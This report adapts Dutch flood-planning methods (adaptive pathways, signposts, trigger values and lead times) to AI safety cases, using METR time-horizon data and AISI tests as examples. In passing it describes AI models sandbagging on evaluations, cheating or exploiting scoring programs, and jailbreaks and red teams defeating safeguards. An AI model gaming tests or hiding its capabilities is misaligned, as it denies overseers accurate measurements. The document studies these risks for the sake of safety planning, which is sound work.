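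Haasnoot and colleagues explain that for this to work, the model must be fast and simple, yet accurate enough to show the relative effects of different actions on every indicator over time. The analysts also have to define a robust sequence of actions, meaning one that performs acceptably across many futures. A flexible plan costs little in a mild future and more in a harsh one, so a definition that penalizes variation in cost will exclude flexible plans because they save money when the future is mild.

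An AI developer would have trouble meeting these requirements. Engineers can check a simplified river model against more detailed ones, and check those against measurements of real rivers. A model of attackers is harder to test, because attackers change their behaviour in response to safeguards and serious attacks are too rare to provide a proper test. A computer could still rank thousands of sequences of safeguards, but the ranking would mostly reflect its programmers' assumptions about attackers. For now, a developer would do better to draw a small map by expert judgement, as the Dutch did for the IJsselmeer, and to state on the map that it was made that way.

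### A sequence of AI safety arguments

Pathways are now used well beyond flood defence. PreventionWeb reports that a review with Haasnoot as lead author mapped examples from 355 studies and assessed 238 pathways studies and applications in detail. These cover subjects such as farming, forestry, urban drainage and heat, and the review treats them as ways of adapting to climate change. Using a pathway for an AI safety case would be a larger step, because one argument would replace another.

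A 2024 account by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, can be read as the beginning of such a pathway, although AISI does not present it as one. According to AISI, the models of the time lacked the capabilities needed for certain severe harms, such as humans irreversibly losing control of AI. Tests of what the models could do were therefore enough to argue that they were safe from those harms. Much more capable models might require other kinds of argument and evidence. With some of the possibilities that AISI mentions, the map might have three lines:

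| Argument | Possible evidence | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unable to cause the harm | Tests of its capabilities | The model becomes able to cause the harm, alone or with tools that others supply |
| The model might cause the harm, but safeguards prevent it | A red team, meaning testers who try to defeat the safeguards, fails | Someone can defeat the safeguards |
| The model would not try to cause the harm | Studies of the model's inner workings find no sign of harmful aims | The method can no longer detect harmful aims reliably |

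The last argument deals with harm that the model itself might initiate, so it can't replace the others where the danger is a human criminal. A developer would need separate maps for different harms, and the maps could interfere with one another, as flood safety and water supply do around the IJsselmeer.

The horizontal axis also differs. Dutch planners cannot stop the sea from rising, but a developer can delay releasing a more capable model until the next argument is ready. Waiting helps only with changes in the developer's own models. Other people keep making better tools, and a model that could not cause a harm when the developer tested it may become able to once someone connects it to one of those tools.

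It is less clear that there is a next argument to switch to. In 2024 AISI wrote that nobody could yet build full safety cases for the risks of models significantly more advanced than those of the day. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues also wrote, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". Researchers did not know how to state the main claim, how to measure confidence in an argument, or how far test results would apply elsewhere. They also did not know whether future models might deliberately do badly in tests (sandbagging). If one did, the argument from inability would still appear sound after it had failed, and the developer would not know to switch.

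The argument from safeguards has a similar weakness. AISI points out that a red team's failure is good evidence only if the team was capable and had enough incentive to succeed, which the developer has to argue separately. Researchers also disagreed about whether AI-assisted human supervision would work for systems more capable than people, and whether mathematical proofs of safety were practical. These accounts date from 2024 and probably shortly afterwards, so they are poor evidence of what is possible in 2026. But a developer that puts a later argument on its map should be able to show that someone has written the argument out and tested it.

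Around the IJsselmeer, engineers already know how to raise the lake, but crops that tolerate salt or drought still require research. On this evidence, the later safety arguments also needed research. AISI responded much as the Dutch planners propose to, by starting work on safety case sketches, which are detailed guesses at how an argument might run, well before anyone could write the full version. The Dutch could still raise the lake if the crops failed, but a developer whose next argument isn't ready has to restrict the model, withdraw it or not release it. The map should include these options too, because a developer who draws only paths that end in deployment is assuming that a good argument will always be found.

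If a replacement argument shares a premise with the current one, the same change can undermine both. In the earlier example, a new tool cut the time testers needed to defeat a model's safeguards from 200 hours to five. A stronger safeguard of the same kind might raise that time again, but the next tool could reduce it. Like raising the lake a little further each time, this approach works as long as the pressure grows slowly. Offering the model only to verified customers depends on a different premise, that attackers cannot pass as such customers, so it is more likely to survive a sudden improvement in tools.

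### Why an open-weight release is different

A developer can restrict or withdraw a model only while it controls access. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can add a filter, watch for suspicious use, limit some functions to certain customers or switch the model off. Buhl and colleagues describe a case in which a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, appears on social media. The company's incident team can consult the safety case to decide whether the existing safeguards need to be improved.

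If the team releases a model's weights and later decides that the safeguards need improving, it cannot improve the copies that people already have. It could publish a better version, but nobody would have to use it, and someone who wanted to cause harm could keep the old one and retrain it to remove its safeguards. On a pathways map, the release is a line with no transfer stations to any change the developer might make to the released model. The remaining options, such as repairing the software that attackers would exploit, mostly depend on other people.

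The safety case for an open-weight model therefore has to hold for as long as the copies could do serious harm, even if people use them with tools that don't exist yet. An argument from inability can sometimes meet this standard. If a model is so weak that even much better tools would not make it dangerous, the developer gives up little by losing the power to withdraw it. That power matters more the closer the model is to the tipping point.

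The order of decisions matters here, as it does for the lake. A company that begins with restricted access can publish the weights later, when it knows more about what people do with the model, but it cannot recall weights it has already published. This favours restricted access when the safety argument is in serious doubt. It doesn't settle every case, because outside researchers can't freely examine or adapt the model until the weights are published, and withholding them preserves very little if people can already download an equally capable model. Restricted access also keeps the choice open only while the company can protect the weights, since a thief could publish them.

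Even a model that stays on the company's computers can become difficult to withdraw. If hospitals and banks build their systems around it, switching it off will do more damage each year, just as new houses along the shore would make it harder to raise the water level of the IJsselmeer. The Dutch case includes proposed rules on construction to prevent that. An AI developer could write contracts that allow it to withdraw the model at short notice, and keep an older, less capable model running for customers to fall back on.

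## Lead time: how early a trigger must be set

A trigger set at the tipping point comes too late because a fallback takes time to put in place, so planners have to work out how much earlier to set it. Suppose a developer needs four months to move customers to an older, less capable model. If it starts on the day its safety argument fails, it will spend those months either offering a model it can't show is safe or offering none. Flood defences can take decades. The Dutch began planning the barrier across the Eastern Scheldt in 1960 and finished building it in 1986.

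### Counting back from the tipping point

*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) subtracts the lead time from the date of the tipping point to find the decision node, the latest moment at which planners can choose a replacement policy and still have it working in time. If they choose later, they will miss their objective from the tipping point until the new policy takes effect.

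Each replacement has its own decision node. Large pumps usually take 2 to 10 years to plan and build, and storm surge barriers 20 to 40, so the deadline for choosing a barrier may pass years before the deadline for choosing pumps. The lead time is also shorter if engineers can build on an earlier measure, and longer if they first have to remove one.

Construction is only part of the lead time. A change in the national flood strategy requires a public debate, and ENW advised the Dutch government that this preparation may matter more than the time needed to carry out the strategy. It also found that the government's report on decision dates did not always justify its lead times. An AI developer could underestimate its lead time by counting only the weeks its engineers need to write a new filter. The developer also has to agree that the filter is necessary, test it, write a safety argument that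 relies on it and get that argument approved.

Planners must also allow for monitoring delay, the time between a signpost reaching some value and the responsible people finding out. If a company checks a signpost every three months and needs two weeks to analyse the results, the delay can be as long as three and a half months. The signpost must therefore reach its trigger before the tipping point by at least the lead time plus the monitoring delay.

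### When the signpost changes steadily

Call the tipping point x\*, the lead time L and the monitoring delay M. If the signpost rises at a steady rate r, it will rise by r(L + M) before the response is working. The trigger must be lower than the tipping point by that amount:

trigger = x\* − r(L + M)

In a hypothetical case, a drainage policy fails at 0.8 m of sea-level rise, and the lead time and monitoring delay total 20 years.

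| Rate of rise | Rise in 20 years | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm a year | 0.1 m | 0.7 m |
| 10 mm a year | 0.2 m | 0.6 m |
| 20 mm a year | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |

The tipping point is 0.8 m in every row, but the trigger depends on how fast the sea rises, so planners who revise their forecast have to recalculate their triggers. Peter Glas, then the Dutch government's commissioner for flood protection and water supply, told Dutch Water Sector that for large barriers and locks, the time until the sea reaches a given level matters more than the level. He expected work on replacing the barriers to start 10 years earlier if global warming exceeded 2 degrees, and 20 years earlier if it reached 4.

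Planners who assume the wrong rate of sea-level rise can set the trigger far too late or far too early. If they set it at 0.7 m and the sea then rises by 20 mm a year, they have five years to do work that takes twenty. If they set it at 0.4 m and the sea rises by only 5 mm a year, the policy will last another 80 years, so they will have started 60 years too soon.

Planners can reduce the problem by monitoring the rate as well as the level, and starting when the present level plus r(L + M) reaches the tipping point. This still gives too little time if the rise is accelerating. Suppose the sea is rising by 5 mm a year and the rate increases by 0.5 mm a year every year. Over 20 years the acceleration adds ½ × 0.5 × 20² = 100 mm to the 100 mm expected at the present rate, so the trigger should be 0.6 m, not 0.7 m. ENW found that the Dutch report on decision dates mentioned the effect of a faster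 rise but did not systematically work out alternative timelines for it.

### When the signpost doubles

Some measures of AI capability grow by doubling. If a signpost doubles every T months, it stands at half the tipping point T months before reaching it, and at a quarter 2T months before. In general:

trigger = x\* · 2^(−(L + M)/T)

The safety margin is now a proportion of the tipping point, and each extra doubling time of delay halves the trigger. If the signpost halves instead of doubling, the exponent changes sign. The earlier premise about tools has a tipping point of 40 hours. If the testers' time halves every four months and the response takes six months, the trigger is 40 × 2^1.5, or about 113 hours. If the testers' time starts at 200 hours, the company must begin its response just over three months into the premise's nine.

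The best-known measure that grows in this way comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model should have a 50% chance of completing. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

Suppose a safety argument fails once models can complete 16-hour tasks half the time, and that the lead time and monitoring delay add up to six months. METR (2026) gave three doubling times in January, one for each of the periods to which it fitted a trend:

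| Period | Doubling time | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 8.4 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.1 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 3.8 hours |

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier chart, which puts the trigger at 5.7 hours. The trigger therefore depends heavily on the choice of period and tasks. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although no model had changed.

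The dates on METR's chart show how little time even the lowest trigger might have given a company to respond. METR added the model Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, with a horizon of nearly five hours, which is above the 3.8-hour trigger. If five of the six months were lead time and a company had begun its response that day, it would still have been responding on 8 May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. From then on, the company couldn't have used the chart to determine whether its argument had failed.

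Monitoring delay accounts for some of the six months. METR says that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, that publication can come much later, and that it skips some models. A company that relies on METR's chart has to include all this in M or run its own tests.

### Newer estimates of the rate

Poleg charts METR's results up to April 2026 and gives doubling times of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023, close to METR's January figures. The rate also seems to depend fairly little on how analysts treat the data. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons were less certain.

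But even a well-measured past rate may not hold for the next six months. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in a November 2026 report that Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It called the estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

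This estimate is based on a different index of capability, so it doesn't translate directly into a doubling time for METR's horizon. But it does show that a developer should allow for the doubling time getting shorter. If it fell from four months to two months, the trigger for the 16-hour argument would fall from 5.7 hours to 2 hours.

Growth in time horizons may also slow. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking them thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models made the easier increase during the years METR used to estimate its doubling times, so some of that growth may not be repeated.

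*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November, and Newsroom America reports that it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful. These results leave the doubling time uncertain, so a developer should probably calculate its trigger for several doubling times, including one shorter than any METR has measured, and recalculate it whenever new results appear.

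### Acting too early and acting too late

*Graphical Instruments for a timely adaptation to Climate Change* defines adapting on time as acting late enough to avoid unnecessary costs but early enough to prevent avoidable damage. It recommends testing a set of triggers before adopting the policy that depends on them. Its method compares possible trigger values by how confident planners could be, when a signpost reaches each value, that they need to act.

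In the same test on the 16-hour argument, a developer that chooses the 8.4-hour trigger, which suits slow growth, will respond about 100 days late if the horizon then doubles every 89 days. If it chooses the 3.8-hour trigger and the horizon doubles every 196 days, it will be ready about 220 days early.

Whether it is worse to act too early or too late depends on what the developer has to do. For a dike, acting early ties up money, and the engineers may build for conditions that never occur. For an AI model, customers might lose a useful function months before anyone could have misused it. If this happens often, staff may also stop taking triggers seriously. Acting late exposes people to the harm the safety argument was supposed to rule out.

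Suppose every month of lateness causes the same loss, every month of earliness causes the same loss, and the loss from a month of lateness is nine times as large. The trigger with the lowest average loss is then the one that leaves a 1 in 10 chance of being late. Under deep uncertainty nobody can agree on that chance, so this rule can't be used to set a trigger, but it can still be used to identify a bad one. A developer that bases its trigger on its median forecast has accepted about an even chance of being late, which makes sense only if a month of lateness is no worse than a month of earliness. That is hard to believe for serious misuse. The developer may find it easier to believe than others do, because it bears the losses from acting early while strangers suffer most of the harm from acting late.

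A trigger can also go off too early, however. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse on real work than METR's chart suggests. He adds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the chart predict. If he is right, a trigger based on the chart could go off long before AI can do the work the safety argument covers. How much this matters depends on the harm. Breaking into a computer resembles METR's tasks in one respect, since an attacker can tell at once whether he has succeeded. Running a long fraud against suspicious people is more like the messy work Naam describes.

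Planners can partly avoid this choice by dividing the response into stages. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest that weak signals justify research and preparation, while large investments require stronger evidence. In the water example, with the sea rising by 10 mm a year, planners could begin designing the new works and reserving land at 0.6 m. If construction and the monitoring delay take 10 of the 20 years, they can wait until 0.7 m to decide to build. A false alarm at 0.6 m would then result only in some unneeded designs and land-use restrictions. An AI developer could likewise build and test a stricter filter at an early trigger and switch it on at a later one.

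### When the sea rises faster than planned for

Dutch planners have already studied what happens when there is too little time to adapt. Their national programme had prepared for 0.35 to 1 m of sea-level rise by 2100. Newer research suggested that Antarctic ice might break up much faster than expected, in which case the median projection for the Dutch coast was 1.1 m by 2100 with moderate warming and nearly 2 m with strong warming. Scientists dispute how likely this is, and the researchers who studied the consequences treated it as unlikely but possible.

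With strong warming and rapid ice loss, the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam would no longer meet safety standards by about 2060. If planning and building a replacement takes 30 years, the decision is due around 2030. The Dutch would then have to choose a structure meant to last 100 to 200 years before they know whether the ice is breaking up. On the minister's current schedule, with a replacement no earlier than 2070, the decision could wait until about 2040, given the same lead time.

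A faster rise also shortens the life of the next Dutch measures. A measure designed for half a metre of further rise might last only 10 years instead of 65, so engineers might have to start preparing for 1.5 m before they finish the works for 1 m. These figures depend heavily on the projection. With a different set of projections for rapid ice loss, measures built after 2050 lasted 25 to 35 years instead of 10 to 20.

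Policy pathways were originally expected to keep the same plan if the sea rose faster, with only the dates on the map changing. This holds only while each policy lasts long enough to be worth building. Otherwise, planners have to skip steps, either by building for 2 or 3 m at once or by relying on measures they can expand quickly, such as sand and pumps. But a structure built for 3 m wastes a lot of money if the sea rises by only 1 m, and nobody knows whether ships could bring enough sand every year. Reserving land and laying foundations large enough to carry extra height later would shorten the lead time for the larger step without committing the country to it.

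AI safeguards can become obsolete in the same way. Suppose capabilities double every four months and each new safeguard takes six months to prepare. A safeguard that can handle twice the capability level at its deployment lasts four months, so a developer that starts on the next one only when this one is ready will fall behind. To last six months, each safeguard must handle 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times that level. Otherwise the developer must work on several generations of safeguards at once.

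### When no trigger is early enough

Assuming steady doubling is optimistic, because AI capabilities jump when new models are released. In METR's January table, the horizon goes from 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 121 for o3, and from 214 for GPT-5 to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. A model can be just below the trigger and its successor far above it. Even if successors follow the trend on average, a developer can lose up to one release interval of lead time, so it should add that interval to L + M. If the release interval and the doubling time are both four months, the trigger for the 16-hour argument falls from 5.7 hours to 2.8.

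Britain's AISI recently saw a much bigger jump. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy as its hardest test of whether AI can carry out a cyberattack. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the test took five months to design, build and secure, and that AISI said a model solved it "the first time we used it". According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A developer whose trigger was success in half the runs would have had no warning from the older model's results.

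The test is weaker evidence about attacks on real organisations, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But if all three models had the same advantages, those conditions don't explain the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

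A developer can check before deployment whether it will have enough warning. If x₀ is the present value of the signpost, the trigger lies above it only when

x\* > x₀ · 2^((L + M)/T)

Suppose the best models have a horizon of 8 hours on the day of deployment, the doubling time is four months, and the response takes six months. The argument must hold until models reach a horizon of about 23 hours. If it holds only until 16 hours, the signpost has already passed the trigger, and the developer should have begun its response before deploying the model.

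The developer could widen the margin, for instance by removing some of the model's functions so that the argument still holds when outside tools are much better. This quickly becomes difficult, because going a year before reaching the trigger would require an argument that holds until about 180 hours. Shortening the lead time by preparing the response before deployment will often be easier. The engineers build and test the stricter filter and write the safety argument for the restricted model in advance. They then need only enough time to notice the change and switch the filter on, which might be a few days. Haasnoot and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for flood defences that take a long time to build and protect against very serious damage. Waiting for a signal may be too risky in such cases, so the government has to decide in advance.

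Preparation can't shorten every lead time. For an open-weight model, which its developer can't withdraw, the decision node is the moment of release.

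## Signposts: what to monitor, and whether the signal comes in time

A trigger is useful only if someone can measure the signpost and learn the result early enough to act. This is hard even for sea level rise, which can take decades to distinguish from year-to-year variation. AI capabilities change much faster, but the tests that measure them can stop working within months.

### Five steps for choosing signposts

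*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, the article that defines the decision node, also explains how to choose signposts. Haasnoot and colleagues worked out the procedure for the Delta Programme, the Dutch national plan for flood protection and fresh water. It has five steps:

1. List the plan's key decisions, its tipping points and the assumptions it can't do without.
2. Ask which developments could bring a decision forward or make an assumption false.
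3. Choose signposts that would reveal those developments.
4. Check whether each signpost can give a timely and reliable signal.
5. Select a combination that will also convince the people who have to act.

Dutch planners assume that the Rhine can't bring more than 18,000 cubic metres of water a second into the country, because higher flows would flood parts of Germany first. If Germany built higher dikes, this assumption could become false without any change in the climate. To avoid missing such developments, the planners use a grid. Its columns are climate change, socio-economic developments, knowledge and innovation, and what society wants. Its rows follow each development from its causes, through the water system, to its effects.

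The small safety case used in earlier sections already lists its external premises, so most of the first step is done. For the second step, the developer might list a new open-weight model, leaked attack software, and criminals with more money and patience. The developer could detect the effect of the model or the software by tracking how long testers need with the best obtainable tools. That time would not reflect the criminals' money or patience, so the premise about what attackers will do needs its own signpost, such as the amount of work behind recent attacks on similar models.

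Haasnoot and colleagues judge signposts by five criteria. A signpost must be measurable. It must be timely enough for people to prepare and carry out a response, and reliable enough that it seldom gives a false alarm or misses a real change. It must also convince the people who have to act, and have "institutional connectivity", meaning that it fits the way the responsible organisations make decisions. The Dutch list names a body to monitor each signpost. An AI developer should also name the person who must respond, because the staff who run its tests may have no power to restrict a model.

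By 2018 the Delta Programme had applied only part of this. It treated an observed trend or change in frequency as a signal, but set no specific values at which planners had to act. Planners can see from a trend that conditions are changing, but not whether they have three years left or thirty. Some of the people involved also doubted that the programme needed this kind of monitoring, because it already used scenarios and updated its plans every six years. Six years is short compared with the life of a dike, but an AI safety argument whose premise may last nine months would need a fixed review every few weeks to serve the same purpose.

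### Early signals and convincing signals

Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish environment signposts, which track external conditions such as sea level, from performance signposts, such as flood frequency and damage, which show how well a policy still meets its objective. Environment signposts usually give an earlier signal because they are closer to the cause and fewer other things affect them. Flood damage, for example, also depends on how many houses people have built and where a storm happens to strike. But preventing damage is the purpose of the policy, so a rise in damage is more likely to persuade officials to act.

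Planners face the same choice between different measurements of one development. The Delta Programme monitors both global mean sea level and the level along the Dutch coast, because a trend is detectable sooner in the global figure. But the dikes have to withstand the local sea, which may rise faster or slower than the average. At the Maeslant barrier, the programme counts both actual closures and alarms that warn of a possible closure. Alarms are more frequent, so a change in their number should show up earlier.

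An AI developer could likewise count the attempts at misuse that its safeguards block. This number is harder to interpret than the barrier's alarms, because a fall could mean either that attackers have given up or that they have learned to get past the safeguards unnoticed.

Workshops suggest that people wait for a convincing signal even when an earlier one is available. For *Transient scenarios for robust climate change adaptation* (2015), Haasnoot, Schellekens and colleagues showed students, water professionals and policymakers a simulated century of Rhine flows, 25 years at a time, and asked after each part whether they would take action against floods. In one series, almost nobody would act after 25 or 50 years. The next 25 years contained two extreme flows, and everyone wanted to act immediately. No more extremes followed, and some participants concluded that they had acted too late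 or spent the money on the wrong thing.

The same researchers ran more than 50 sessions of a river management game, with similar results. Players looked for climate change in the extreme flows but couldn't tell whether a series included it. They tended to overlook low flows, which would have been a better indicator. These were not controlled experiments, but even people who worked on the Delta Programme reacted to floods instead of anticipating them. Staff at an AI company could make the same mistake after a year without a serious attack.

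### How long a trend takes to appear

Suppose the sea at one gauge rises by b = 2 mm a year on average. Individual years differ from this trend at random, with a standard deviation of s = 30 mm, and each year's deviation is independent of the others. After n years, the standard error of the estimated trend, which is the typical error that the random variation causes, is about s√(12/n³). The trend stands out at z standard errors when b equals z times that amount. Solving for n gives:

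n ≈ (12 s² z² / b²)^(1/3)

With z = 2, this is the cube root of 10,800 (12 × 900 × 4 / 4), or about 22 years. If the random variation were half as large, or the sea rose twice as fast, it would be about 14 years.

Even after 22 years, the estimated trend has only about an even chance of exceeding two standard errors, because random variation is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. Planners have to wait about 31 years for a 90% chance, and longer still if high years tend to follow high years, because each new observation then adds less information.

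Changes in extreme events take even longer to detect because extremes are rare. In *Understanding the detectability of potential changes to the 100-year peak storm surge*, Ceres, Forest and Keller (2017) used the tide gauge at the southern tip of Manhattan as a test case. The surge that has a 1% chance of being exceeded there in any year is about 2.6 m. For each experiment, they simulated 100,000 records, each 200 years long, in which this surge grew by a metre per century. Even their fastest method took 90 to 120 years to detect the growth in half the records. Many early detections also disappeared in later decades. A barrier built in New York could therefore wear out before the growth was detected.

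Measured river flows are just as hard to interpret. GRDC, an archive of river-flow records, analysed 195 long series of yearly peak flows and found a significant increase in 27, a significant decrease in 31 and no significant change in the other 137. This result doesn't support the idea that floods are growing everywhere, but it doesn't rule out growth in those 137 rivers, because a test can't detect a weak trend in a river whose flow varies greatly.

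Planners can do better by monitoring something other than the extremes. In the 2015 study, Haasnoot, Schellekens and colleagues simulated 20 series of Rhine flows without climate change and 20 with strong warming, all beginning in 2001. They counted a value in a warming series as a signal when it fell outside the range of the series without climate change.

| Signpost | Signal in half the series by | Signal in all series by |
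|---|---|---|
| Average flow in the dry season | 2024 | 2036 |
| Days with a flow below 1,200 m³ per second | 2029 | 2050 |
| Days with a flow above 6,000 m³ per second | 2043 | Not by 2100 |
| Peak flow expected once in 10 years | 2050 | Not by 2100 |
| Low flow expected once in 10 years | 2078 | 2096 |
| Average flow in the wet season | Not by 2100 | Not by 2100 |

Average dry-season flow gives a signal decades before peak flows do. Planners could use it as an early warning of floods, because the same climate scenario brings drier summers and higher winter peaks. This works only if summer flows and winter peaks change together. With moderate warming, no signpost in the table gave a signal in half the series before 2088.

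Another remedy is to combine records from several rivers. The Delta Programme's list includes extreme flows in ten rivers of north-western Europe, and Deltaprogramma's *Signaal 2. Trendanalyse rivierafvoeren in Noordwest Europa* (2024) analyses river-flow trends in that region. If ten records had the same trend and independent random variation, averaging them would cut the 22 years in the example to about 10. But neighbouring rivers share the same weather. If the correlation between each pair were 0.5, ten records would still need about 18 years, and adding more rivers would never bring this below 17.

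### Choosing a combination

Planners need a way to compare signposts, because an early one may be less relevant and a relevant one may be noisy. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2019) defines a signpost's informativeness as its relevance times its observability. A signpost is relevant if it follows the uncertainty the policy depends on. It is observable if planners can determine its true value from the data, which requires accuracy (little systematic error) and precision (little random error).

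They tested this on Niamey, the capital of Niger, with an imaginary policy that begins in 1985. The city's levees hold back flows of up to 2,000 m³ per second, and the government will raise them if it expects larger flows more than once in 25 years. One possible signpost is the average of the yearly peak flows over the past 15 years. It is fairly precise, but it hardly responds if floods become more variable without becoming larger on average. The highest flow of the past 25 years responds to both changes, but it is noisy because it depends on a single flood.

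In the observed flow records, the 15-year average began to rise in 1997 and passed the highest of its possible trigger values in 2012. The 25-year maximum stayed below its lowest trigger value until 2010, then rose quickly and gave a signal with fairly high confidence in 2012. Raso and colleagues therefore see the average as an early warning and the maximum as confirmation, though they admit some doubt remained about whether Niamey needed higher levees.

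They add two criteria for the whole set of signposts. Completeness means that the set covers every uncertainty that could make the policy fail, though one signpost can cover several. If heavier rain and new buildings both increase a river's flow, and the response to either is a higher levee, planners can monitor just the flow. Parsimony means using no more signposts than necessary. Two signposts that depend on the same thing will usually agree, which can give planners a false sense of confirmation.

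Several AI coding tests could create this illusion if they use similar problems and the developer has trained its model on problems of that kind. The scores would then rise together whether or not the model has become better at real work.

Raso and colleagues would still allow an occasional extra signpost, because it may reveal something that none of the planners' hypotheses explains. Suppose testers still need 200 hours to get past a model's safeguards, but the price that criminals charge for access without safeguards collapses. The developer's stated premises would not explain the collapse in price, so it would be a good reason to reassess the argument. Haasnoot and colleagues warn that planners who monitor only what their plan mentions may overlook other important developments, and recommend scanning more widely as well.

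### False and missed alarms

A stricter trigger produces fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time*, calculated both kinds of error for the Afsluitdijk dam. In their example, planners raise the dam if its yearly chance of failure reaches 1 in 5,000, and remove part of it to make room for nature if the chance falls to 1 in 12,000. The researchers compared signposts by simulating the readings planners might see in the present climate and at each tipping point.

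The ten-year rate of sea-level rise was an excellent signpost when only sea level changed, but it could hardly distinguish the tipping point from present conditions when storm surges became stronger instead. The 20-year average of annual highest water levels detected both kinds of danger. A trigger between 2.3 and 2.6 m for this average minimized the expected cost of errors.

Planners could not use the same signpost to decide when it was safe to make the dam smaller, because every trigger value produced too many errors of one kind or the other. Adding data from four neighbouring gauges improved the result, although the calculation assumed that the gauges were independent. Where no trigger is good enough, Raso and colleagues advise planners to find better signposts or choose a fixed plan that works in all the scenarios. For an AI developer, a fixed plan might mean never offering the most dangerous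 functions to the public.

The 40-hour tipping point from the earlier sections illustrates how these errors could affect a safety argument. Suppose the time testers need halves every four months, and luck and skill vary enough that about a third of teams take less than half or more than twice the true time. If the developer tests one team every four months, the trend does not reach two standard errors until the fourth test, a year after the first. The premise lasts only about nine months, so it has already failed by then.

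The developer therefore can't wait for a trend and has to respond to single results. The table compares the 113-hour trigger described earlier with a more cautious one of 140 hours. A false alarm is a result below the trigger when the true time is still 200 hours. A missed alarm is a result above the trigger when the true time has already fallen to 80 hours.

| Test | Trigger | False alarm | Missed alarm |
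|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 113 hours | 21% | 31% |
| One team | 140 hours | 30% | 21% |
| Average of four teams | 113 hours | 5% | 16% |
| Average of four teams | 140 hours | 15% | 5% |

Moving the trigger reduces one error but increases the other, while hiring more teams reduces both. At 80 hours the developer has only four months left for a response that takes six, so it should be willing to pay for the extra teams. A better signpost also reduces disagreement about where to set the trigger among people who care about different errors.

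### AI tests that stop working

Random error is easier to reduce through repeated measurement in AI than in rivers, because a developer can run an automated test a thousand times in a week, while a hydrologist gets only one annual peak flow each year. But repeating a test doesn't help if it no longer measures what it should.

METR's time horizon measurements, for example, become unreliable at the point where the 16-hour argument fails. In June 2026 METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. The argument still holds if the lowest figure is right, but it failed long ago if either of the others is.

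All three figures are well above the 5.7-hour trigger that the argument requires if horizons double every four months. A developer that had adopted this trigger would already be responding, whichever figure was right. This is partly why early triggers are useful, but the developer still wouldn't know whether its argument had failed.

How to score a run in which the model cheated depends on the premise being tested. If the premise is that models can't complete long pieces of work, a run in which the model tricks the scoring program is not a counterexample and should count as a failure. If the premise is that models can't break into computer systems, the same trick may be evidence against the premise. The developer should choose the scoring rule before it sees the results, as with the main outcome of the biology trial.

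A test can also lose its value because of what is in it. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, was once a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI dropped it in February 2026, after its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the problems audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. Remembered answers can push a weak model's score above a trigger, and faulty tests can keep a strong model's score below it.

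A test's upper limit can be treated like a policy's tipping point, with its own lead time. AISI needed five months to build its Zero Energy cyberattack test, and a model solved it the first time it was used. Suppose an evaluator also needs five months to replace a set of tasks that is reliable up to 16 hours, and that models' time horizons double every four months. It has to start work by the time the best model's horizon reaches 16 × 2^(−5/4), or about 6.7, hours. For the new tasks to last a year, they have to measure horizons up to 128 hours. The evaluator would have to pay experts to spend about three weeks on a task that long, or else estimate how long it takes a person.

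### Measurements that change behaviour

Developers, models and attackers, unlike a river, may all respond to being measured, and each can make a signpost misleading in a different way.

Developers want high scores when they advertise a model, so they may train it on tasks that resemble a well-known test. When a high score would oblige them to restrict the model, they have the opposite incentive and may test it less thoroughly. A model may deliberately do badly when it recognises a test, or exploit the scoring program to raise its score. Attackers have reason to keep their best tools secret, because developers will repair any weakness they learn about.

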